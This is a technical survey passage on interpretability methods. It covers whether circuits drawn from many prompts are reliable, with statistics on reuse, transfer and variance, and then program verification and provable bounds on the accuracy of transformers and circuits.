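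The families were clearest when the comparison included the signal that each connection carried. Comparing only the attention heads and MLPs, or only the connections between them, gave weaker clusters. In GPT-2 Small, for example, both families use the same attention head to copy the name to the output. When the correct name comes second, the head finds it partly from a signal that marks the second item in a pair. When the correct name comes first, that signal would pick out the wrong person, so the head uses more general cues about sentence structure.

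Averaging across such families can produce a graph that describes none of the prompts. For example, half of the prompts might use feature A and the other half feature B, each with a contribution of 2.

| | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| First family | 2 | 0 |
| Second family | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

In the averaged graph, both features make moderate contributions, but no prompt in either family combines them that way. A threshold above 50% would remove both features, although every prompt depends on one of them. The union would keep both but would not show that they are alternatives.

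Franco and colleagues instead choose as each family's representative the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. Because this circuit comes from a real prompt, its parts were all in use together at least once. It does not show how much the rest of the family varies, so an analyst should report the distances as well.

A sample may also miss a family. If a family makes up 5% of the inputs, there is a 36% chance that 20 independently drawn prompts will include none from it. Franco and colleagues wrote equal numbers of prompts for each template. This is a good way to find families, but it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary text.

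### When a mixed circuit passes the test

Testing a pooled circuit may not reveal whether it mixes several mechanisms, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They used a common method that scores every connection between a model's components on each example, averages the scores across examples, and keeps the connections with the highest averages. They applied it to addition, to questions about which object is in which box, and to an equal mixture of the two. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit.

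| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on box questions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture works on both tasks, but it is mostly two circuits put together. Of its connections, 15% occur only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. Its high scores support the claim that it is sufficient for the two sets of test questions, but they are not evidence that the tasks share a mechanism.

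Even within one task, a circuit found on some prompts may not work on others. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs of variants, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues therefore recommend clustering the examples by their scores before averaging.

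However, different graphs can reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a simple copying task and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 circuits they extracted differed with token frequency, but connections found with one set of tokens also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, keeping only the connections found in most conditions yielded a circuit that recovered at least 99% of the original circuits' performance on the tested inputs.

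Repeating the search with tokens of similar frequency also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that a model often has several routes that can do the same job. The search removes connections one at a time, so small differences in the inputs can determine which route it keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The circuits for the two rules differed in structure and function.

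Their circuits connect whole attention heads and MLPs, so the results don't show whether the features inside these components differ. The transfer test can still help an analyst decide whether to pool two families of attribution graphs. If a circuit from each family works on prompts from the other, the differences between the circuits may be due to the search, and pooling the families is reasonable. If either circuit fails, the analyst should keep the families separate.

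## Two tests of circuits drawn from many inputs

A part of a model may recur in the circuits of many prompts because the prompts' task requires it, or because the model uses it for almost everything. Two sets of prompts may also produce different circuits even though the model handles both the same way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how often the same parts recur across a task's prompts and whether those parts matter more to that task than to others. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different work on one another's inputs.

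### Building a consensus circuit

Li and Subramani studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, none larger than about 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, naming the recipient in a sentence about two people, recalling an object's colour, and answering two sets of science questions, one easy and one hard. For each task, they used 1,000 examples to find circuits and 200 others to test them.

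They built circuits from two kinds of unit. The larger units were components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks), of which the models have 234 to 1,188. The smaller units were single MLP neurons, of which the models have about 229,000 to 350,000.

Measuring a unit's importance exactly takes two versions of a prompt. The corrupted version changes as little as possible but has a different correct answer. The analyst runs the model on the original prompt, replaces the unit's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt, and records the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. Repeating this for every neuron on every example would take far too long, so Li and Subramani used an estimate called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

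1. Run the model on both prompts and calculate how much the unit's activation changes.
2. Blend the two prompts in five different proportions by mixing the vectors that represent their tokens. For each blend, compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the log-probability changes with the unit's activation.
3. Multiply the change in activation by the average gradient.

One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all units. A simpler method, EAP, uses only the gradient at the original prompt, so it can miss an important unit whose gradient is close to zero there.

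The top-scoring 10% of units on example i form its circuit, C_i. The consensus circuit S_P contains every unit that appears in at least a share P of these circuits. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that the consensus circuit covers, averaged over all n examples:

reuse = (1/n) Σ |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

Suppose three examples have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. With P = 50%, the consensus circuit is {a, b, c}. It covers three quarters of the first two circuits and half of the third, so reuse is 67%. With P = 100%, only a and b remain, and reuse is 50%.

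To find out whether a consensus circuit matters, Li and Subramani set its activations to zero and measured accuracy on the held-out examples. Disabling any large part of a model does some damage, so they also disabled a control set of the same size and composition, chosen at random from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

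If a model normally gets everything right, scores 80% without the control set and scores 20% without the circuit, necessity is 0.6.

The specificity gap is the damage from disabling a task's own circuit minus the average damage from disabling the circuits of the other five tasks. If accuracy falls by 70 percentage points in the first case and by an average of 40 in the second, the gap is 30 points.

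### Components that recur on every task

The table gives the results for a 50% threshold. The second method, relevance patching (RelP), also multiplies a change in activation by a gradient but computes the gradient by different rules.

| Units | Method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
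| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Under EAP-IG, the component circuits are consistent and necessary, but disabling a task's own circuit does only slightly more damage than disabling another task's. The neuron circuits are much more specific, but they cover very little of what the method found important on any one example.

The composition of the component circuits explains much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its average circuit for an addition problem had 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Such a circuit contains almost all of the model's MLP blocks, so it is bound to recur, and disabling it would damage almost any task. The necessity score is also hard to interpret because too few MLP blocks remain outside the circuit to form a matching control set.

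In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the consensus circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, which carries no information about the task.

Stricter thresholds reduced reuse. For components under EAP-IG, mean reuse was 60.8% when a component had to appear in 85% of the circuits and 38.5% when it had to appear in all of them. For neurons, it was effectively zero by 85%. If a component appears in all 1,000 circuits, we can be 95% confident, even after correcting for checking up to 1,188 components, that it would be missing from at most about 1% of circuits for prompts drawn in the same way. This limit describes how often the method selects the component, and it would apply equally to a component that the model needs for every task.

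Even the components that two tasks' circuits did not share were usually not specific to one task. Li and Subramani compared tasks in pairs and disabled only the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. For most tasks, this hurt the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Addition was the exception. Disabling its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

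The choice of attribution method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. An analyst who reports that a component recurs in 90% of circuits should therefore name the method, since another method might rarely select that component.

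### Features that recur and features that choose the answer

Li and Subramani found preliminary evidence that features do not combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. They studied Gemma-2-2B, using features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while components reached at least 91% on every task. Most of the difference in reuse between features and neurons came from the addition task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, which makes them easier to read.

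In the recipient task, disabling the consensus circuit, the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the circuits, left accuracy at 100%. Disabling each prompt's own top-scoring features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, reducing its probability by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. The second intervention disabled many more features, roughly 1,100 to 3,100 per prompt, and that may account for some of the difference.

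These results may not apply to attribution graphs, which use transcoders. Li and Subramani did not test such graphs, and their tasks did not include writing longer text or reasoning in several steps.

### Copying common and rare words

Low reuse does not show that a model solves each example differently. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues gave to five Pythia models, the words change between examples but the required computation stays the same. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and then the first five again. It has to predict the target. If the text begins "river candle stone maple north garden" and later repeats "river candle stone maple north", the answer is "garden".

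They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data. Each band contained 703 lower-case words, with the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each condition, they generated three separate datasets and extracted a circuit from each dataset for each of the five models, which have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits.

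They used an algorithm called ACDC, which goes through the connections between components one at a time. It replaces the value each connection carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, and permanently removes the connection if the model's output changes by less than a set amount. The overlap columns in the table give the Jaccard index for the remaining connections.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
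|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. But the accuracy columns show that the circuits work nearly as well on other bands as on their own, so the difference in overlap is not enough to conclude that the models process rare and common words differently. The accuracy figures come from a cross-condition transfer test, in which an analyst finds a circuit on one kind of input, disables everything outside it, and runs it on another kind.

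Most of the structural variation also appears when the words come from the same band. Between 87% and 93% of the connections that appeared in only one condition appeared in only one of that condition's three datasets.

A strict intersection does badly here too. In the 1.4B model, the connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those found in three or more recovered at least 99%. ACDC may keep different routes in different conditions, in which case the intersection drops them all.

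A high average transfer score can mask poor transfer in one direction. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits are larger and include most of the connections in the common-word circuits. A circuit found on common words can therefore be insufficient for rare words even if the model uses the same mechanism to copy both.

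They also ran a test that does not depend on the extracted circuits. They took the model's internal state just before the answer on one prompt and inserted it while the model processed another. In models above 70M parameters, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses between "is" and "are". The circuits again differed but transferred well between bands. This time, rare words did not tend to produce larger circuits.

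### Could the transfer test have found a difference?

To check the transfer test, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to follow two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the later attention heads impaired copying but not table answers, while disabling the later MLPs impaired table answers but not copying. The researchers had therefore confirmed, before searching for circuits, that the two rules used different parts of these six models.

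In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. To measure transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all conditions, added those specific to one condition, and recorded the gain in accuracy. Transfer efficiency is

gain on the other conditions / gain on the same condition

It was between 81% and 97% for the word-frequency bands but about −6% for the two rules, so connections found for one rule did not help with the other. The method can detect separate mechanisms in small models built to have them, but it may miss some in a larger model trained on ordinary text.

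The copying experiment also had limited statistical power. A circuit's advantage on its own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a model used a special mechanism for 1% of the rare words, losing it would lower accuracy on rare words by at most one percentage point, so the test would probably miss it.

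The experiment found an own-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues think it came from replacing activations with values from corrupted prompts, because it disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead. But using zeros left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so even a real advantage could have disappeared.

### Connections that the circuit did not select

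The transfer results also depend on what the analyst disables. Suppose a component sends its output to 100 later components and the circuit includes only one of those connections. An edge-level test keeps that connection and disables the other 99, while a source-level test keeps all 100 because the component belongs to the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used both tests on the connections common to all five conditions. Accuracy was higher under the source-level test, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where it was about 97% compared with about 12% under the other test. An analyst who used only the source-level test would think these connections were nearly sufficient, even though most of the model's performance depends on other connections.

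This also limits what Li and Subramani's component results show, because disabling a component cuts off everything it sends. Two tasks could need the same MLP block but use different features inside it or different connections from it, and disabling either task's circuit would then impair the other task. A low specificity gap therefore shows that the tasks share a component, but not that they use it in the same way.

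Together, the two papers show that finding the same circuit across many inputs does not prove it is specific to a task, and that circuits with different structures may still work by the same mechanism.

### How much attribution scores vary

Some of the variation between circuits comes from the scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For estimates from EAP, which uses a single gradient, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

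Variable scores do not necessarily make the average unreliable. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 1,000 independent prompts gives a standard error of

0.5 / √1000 ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6% of the mean. The trouble starts when the analyst applies a cutoff. If many connections have averages close to the cutoff, small errors decide which of them enter the circuit.

To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues created 100 datasets by drawing examples with replacement from the original, and extracted a circuit from each. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.561. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an average overlap of 0.799, but they did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement task, so the two averages cover different tasks.

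Changing the method's settings could produce almost entirely different circuits. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one circuit for the recipient task had an overlap of 0.071 with the most typical one. But these circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so circuits that reproduce the model well may not be as unstable.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher showed in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) that a better estimate can reduce the variation. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, as though the activation changed at a constant rate between the two prompts. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's actual change in that step.

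Suppose a unit raises the output by 10 times its activation, up to an activation of 1, and any further activation has no effect. Between the corrupted and original prompts, its activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first step and from 1 to 10 in the second. The gradients at the start of the two steps are 10 and 0.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 10 × 1 | 10 |
| EAP-IG | 10 × (10 + 0)/2 | 50 |
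| CEAP | 10 × 1 + 0 × 9 | 10 |

When Wu and colleagues extracted circuits from four different samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG.

Circuits found with CEAP still differed between wordings of the same task. In GPT-2 Small, the templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits barely overlapped. Wu and colleagues found similar differences in weight-sparse transformers. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can list every way of wording the task.

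Given the copying experiment, low overlap alone does not show that the model uses different algorithms. Wu and colleagues do describe one case of failed transfer. They used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs on another, and the model shifted towards singular verbs instead. Transfer can therefore fail, but measuring how often it does would require tests on many pairs of templates.

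### Inputs on which a published circuit fails

A circuit can also fail on inputs from the task it was meant to explain. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits perform worst. One circuit completes sentences with the recipient's name, another completes a range of years with a later year, and the third predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's description. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's on all million pairs.

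| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Parameter name | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The year circuit held up best. Even on the ten pairs where it did worst, its most likely answer matched the model's. The worst cases for the recipient circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The dataset included only eight objects, so other objects could cause further failures.

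Some of the divergence may come from the test itself. In uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's test, the corrupted prompt could mention a different object and place, whereas the original dataset changed only the names, so everything outside the circuit carried information about the wrong object as well as the wrong people. For the parameter task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which contained a parameter called `file`.

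They also calculated how many inputs an analyst needs to bound a high percentile of the divergence. With 1,049 independent inputs, the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Like the 3/n limit, this supports a claim about frequency, that at most 1% of inputs from the same distribution have a higher divergence. It doesn't limit how high the divergence can be on those inputs. A single confirmed failure, however, is enough to refute the claim that the circuit is sufficient for the whole task.

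Not every extreme score is a serious failure. A common measure of a circuit's error on one prompt is

|1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

where Q is the change in the output when the corrupted prompt replaces the original. If Q is 0.01 for the model and 0.06 for the circuit, the error is 5, although the two differ by only 0.05. If Q is 0.8 for the model and 0.6 for the circuit, the error is only 0.25, although the difference is four times as large. Wu and colleagues found that most extreme errors on this measure came from prompts where the model's own effect was close to zero. The failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found need another explanation, because KL divergence does not divide by the model's effect.

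*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) later compared four circuits for the recipient task with GPT-2 Small, including on prompts the model gets wrong. With the activations outside each circuit replaced by averages, the circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. On the prompts it got wrong, the circuits mostly gave the correct name, so they could not explain the model's mistakes.

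An average score hides this because the model rarely makes mistakes. In one test set of 26,000 prompts, it made 225, or 0.9%. At that rate, a circuit that matched 99.5% of the model's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones would still agree with the model on 98.8% of prompts.

The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits reproduce them less well. On a set of hard science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Part of the gap arises because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, several of the gaps on science questions shrank or disappeared, but those on the recipient task remained.

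They then searched for the parts that the published recipient circuit had left out. With attention heads restored at 63 combinations of head and position, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors on the 26,000 prompts, up from 14.2%. These prompts had not been used in the search. Agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had left these heads out, although the model's answer depended on them in most of the cases the model got wrong.

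## Observing first and proving afterwards

Some methods use recorded runs only to suggest a general statement, which must then be proved separately for every input. If the runs were misleading, the proof attempt fails, and the analyst loses some time but doesn't accept anything false.

### Daikon and ESC/Java

*Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants* (Nimmer and Ernst, 2001) connected two tools for Java programs. The first, Daikon, looks for invariants, properties that hold every time execution reaches a certain point, such as the start of a method. It works in four steps.

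1. Run the program on a test suite and record the values of its variables at the start and end of each method.
2. Try a fixed list of property types on every combination of up to three variables. Examples are x ≤ y, z = ax + by + c, and "every element of this array is non-zero".
3. Drop a property as soon as one recorded value contradicts it.
4. Drop properties that could easily have held by chance, and report the rest.

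The second tool, ESC/Java, reads the code with Daikon's proposals added as annotations. It uses a theorem prover to check whether each annotation holds in every execution, and warns about those it cannot prove.

If we record the toy program on a thousand ordinary files, `k` is always 0 or 1 when the program calls a handler, so Daikon could propose k ≤ 1. A static checker would reject this, because the code sets `k` to 2 for a tagged file. Adding one tagged file to the tests changes the proposal to k ≤ 2, which a checker can prove from the three assignments in the code. This bound rules out a call to `compare` if we also prove that `k` is never negative and that nothing overwrites the table.

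Nimmer and Ernst give a real example of a false proposal. The textbook class `DisjSets` divides the integers from 0 to n − 1 into groups. It stores them in an array s, where s[i] is −1 if i leads its group and otherwise the number of another member. Daikon proposed that whenever the program merges two groups,

s[n − 2] < n − 1

With eight integers, this means s[6] is less than 7. Since s[6] can only be −1 or a number from 0 to 7, the property fails only if element 6 points to element 7. No test had added element 6 to the group led by element 7. A program that does this and then merges two other groups breaks the property, and ESC/Java correctly failed to prove it.

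| Class | Lines of code | Properties proposed | Expressible in ESC/Java's language | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `StackAr` (a stack) | 40 | 88 | 70 | 70 |
| `DisjSets` | 30 | 144 | 82 | 80 |

ESC/Java proved 150 of the 152 properties it could express, or 65% of all the properties Daikon proposed. More than half of the 150 followed from others, leaving 64 distinct results. The system did less well on seven other small programs, where the initial test suites led Daikon to propose many accidental properties, such as that a fraction's denominator never exceeds 19,719,720.

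ESC/Java could not prove some of Daikon's proposals even though they were true. In a class for fractions, Daikon proposed that negating a fraction leaves its denominator unchanged. This holds because the class keeps every fraction in lowest terms. Daikon had no property type for two numbers having no common factor, so ESC/Java lacked a fact it needed for the proof.

False proposals can also reveal gaps in the tests. One suite always checked that a stack was not empty before removing an item. Daikon therefore proposed that the removal method never returns null, which showed that the suite had not tested the method on an empty stack. Hubbers, in *Integrating Tools for Automatic Program Verification*, also combined Daikon with ESC/Java, along with a tool that checks annotations while the program runs. Combining the tools was relatively easy and improved the specifications.

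### What ESC/Java takes on trust

TamiFlex's call graphs are sound relative to the recorded runs. ESC/Java's proofs also cover unrecorded runs, but they depend on assumptions that may be wrong.

ESC/Java checks parts of a program separately and assumes that the descriptions of unchecked parts are correct. If a library method is annotated as never returning null but sometimes does, a conclusion based on that annotation may be false.

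Nimmer and Ernst's system also declared that no other object shares the array in which a stack keeps its items. Without this assumption, ESC/Java has to allow for some other method changing the array at any time, and can prove very little. The system added the declaration without analysing the code, which Nimmer and Ernst call "potentially unsafe". If a second object did share the array and wrote a null into an occupied slot, ESC/Java would have certified a false property, that occupied slots are never null.

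Preconditions limit the results too. The proof that a new stack starts empty applies only if the requested capacity is not negative. Daikon infers preconditions from the recorded runs, so a property that holds only in the test suite's runs can become a condition on a proved result.

### From fuzz tests to every input under 64 MB

Proving things about real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

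The statements to prove came from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to some of a library's functions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project turned the expected outcomes of 239 such tests into formal statements about programs compiled for RISC-V processors. Claude then wrote proofs that each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB. The proof assistant Rocq has a small kernel that checks every step, and it accepted the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

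The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a meaningful share of them. A proof of this kind for the toy program would cover the tagged file even if nobody knew the tag existed, though the guarantee has limits.

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Any content under 64 MB, including damaged and malicious files | Larger inputs |
| The library functions that the test calls, used as the test uses them | Other functions, and other ways of calling the same ones |
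| Crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions | Wrong results from a program that exits normally |
| A single-threaded program with its libraries built in | Several threads, or libraries loaded at run time |
| RISC-V and Linux as the formal model describes them, with a fixed amount of memory | Faulty hardware, and versions compiled for other processors |

For example, a 32-bit counter that overflows after four billion bytes could still cause a crash on a very large file. The proof would also be correct if `repair` ran without crashing but damaged the file further.

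OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the scale as about 180 million lines of Rocq, or some 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. Trying to prove the statements also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. Where Claude had to patch a bug first, the proof applies only to the patched code, not to the copies already in use. Claude failed to prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications.

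A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification itself may be wrong. The project used recorded runs to check one specification, a formal account of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched this account. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and OpenNET reports that the differences were known edge cases. These runs are evidence that the formal account is accurate, which the proof had to assume.

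Similar results for other processors followed within three weeks. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process running an x86 program, including its standard library. Because the proof is about the binary, it does not depend on the compiler being free of bugs. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal. Their proof is 6.5 million lines long and depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. Lean, another proof assistant, checks the proof, but people still have to judge whether those 26,000 lines are correct.

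### A proved lower bound on a transformer's accuracy

Two researchers on Anthropic's project had earlier worked on proofs about neural networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 parameters. On average, the models are correct on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

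Gross and colleagues first worked out how one of the models does this. Its attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Across the models, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. A 53 therefore gets about 40 times as much attention as a 50, so the output is almost entirely a copy of the 53.

They then turned this account into a proof:

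1. Write a procedure that takes a model's weights and computes a number b.
2. Prove that, for any model with this architecture, b is no higher than the model's accuracy.
3. Run the procedure on the trained weights.

The account of the mechanism guides the design of the procedure, but the proof does not depend on the account being true. Where the account leaves part of the model unexplained, the procedure uses worst-case values. If a model worked in some other way, the procedure would return a low but valid bound. This is why Gross and colleagues could study one model closely and apply the same procedures to all 151. Similarly, a misleading profile makes the program BOLT produces slower, but not incorrect.

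The simplest procedure runs the model on every sequence, without using the mechanism. A shorter one relies on attention computing a weighted average. To check the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12, for example, it is enough to check sequences made from 40, 12 and 5 and sequences made from 40, 12 and 9, with 40 as the largest number and 12 last. If the model is right whenever the remaining number is 5 and whenever it is 9, it is also right for any mixture of the two. The procedure therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, and it allows for the worst order of the earlier numbers.

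| Procedure | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check at most three different numbers at a time | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Consider only two numbers at a time | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second procedure needs about 4 million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The last two rows show why very short proofs give loose bounds. Suppose that two parts of a model both raise the score of the right answer, by amounts that depend on the same number y:

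| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First part | 0 | 10 |
| Second part | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The total is always 10. Minimizing each part separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, because it allows y to have a different value in each part. The correction moves the average effect of y from the second part into the first before taking the minimums, which recovers the 10. In the transformers, the correction doubled the proved accuracy.

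A bound of 70.2% means that the proof does not cover 29.8% of sequences, most of which the model gets right. Random testing could give a tighter figure. If the model answered correctly on 1,000 random sequences, its error rate would be at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The proof's bound is certain, and the proof also identifies particular sequences on which the model must be right.

Both figures are for sequences drawn uniformly at random from all possible sequences. The models copy numbers below about 7 less reliably, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers, so these sequences hardly affect the average. Someone who used a model only on small numbers could see much lower accuracy.

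The bounds can also measure how good an explanation is. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

### Circuits with guarantees over a region

A proof can also cover a circuit's agreement with the full network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for image classifiers by proving that the two outputs stay close over a continuous region of inputs. The region consists of a small ball around each of a few chosen images, containing every version of the image whose pixels differ from it by no more than a set amount. For every input z in the region, the circuit must satisfy

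‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where f_C is the output of the circuit, f_G is the output of the full network and δ is the tolerance. To check this, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use an existing verifier, α,β-CROWN, to bound the difference between the two outputs. Their search removes components one at a time, much as ACDC removes connections, but only if the verifier confirms that the remaining circuit still meets the condition.

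They compared this with a search that tests each removal on sampled inputs instead.

| Images | Time, sampling | Within tolerance over the region | Time, verified | Within tolerance over the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 100% |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 612 s | 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 991 s | 100% |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 180 s | 100% |

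The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 7 to 30 neurons or image filters. For CIFAR-10, the proof took about 13,000 times as long as sampling. The networks are standard benchmarks for verifiers but small compared with current networks. The guarantee also covers only slight changes to the chosen images, so it would almost certainly not cover a new photograph of the same object.

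Hadad and colleagues also address a problem that matters for pooling circuits. In a toy network of theirs, the output should equal the input x₂, and the network combines its components by exclusive or (⊕), which cancels any value that appears twice. Three of the components are

v₁ = x₂

v₂ = x₁

v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂

Two circuits can each be sufficient on all inputs while their union is not. The circuit {v₁} gives the right output on every input, and so does {v₂, v₄}, in which the two copies of x₁ cancel. But their union {v₁, v₂, v₄} gives x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0, which is wrong whenever x₂ is 1.

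They prove that, under a stricter test, adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, so a union of valid circuits is also valid. The circuit must match the network across the region when the removed components are held at fixed values. It must also match on the chosen images when the removed components take any values they could have in a region at least as large. The proof also requires that every combination of those values is itself possible.

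### What keeps these proofs from large language models

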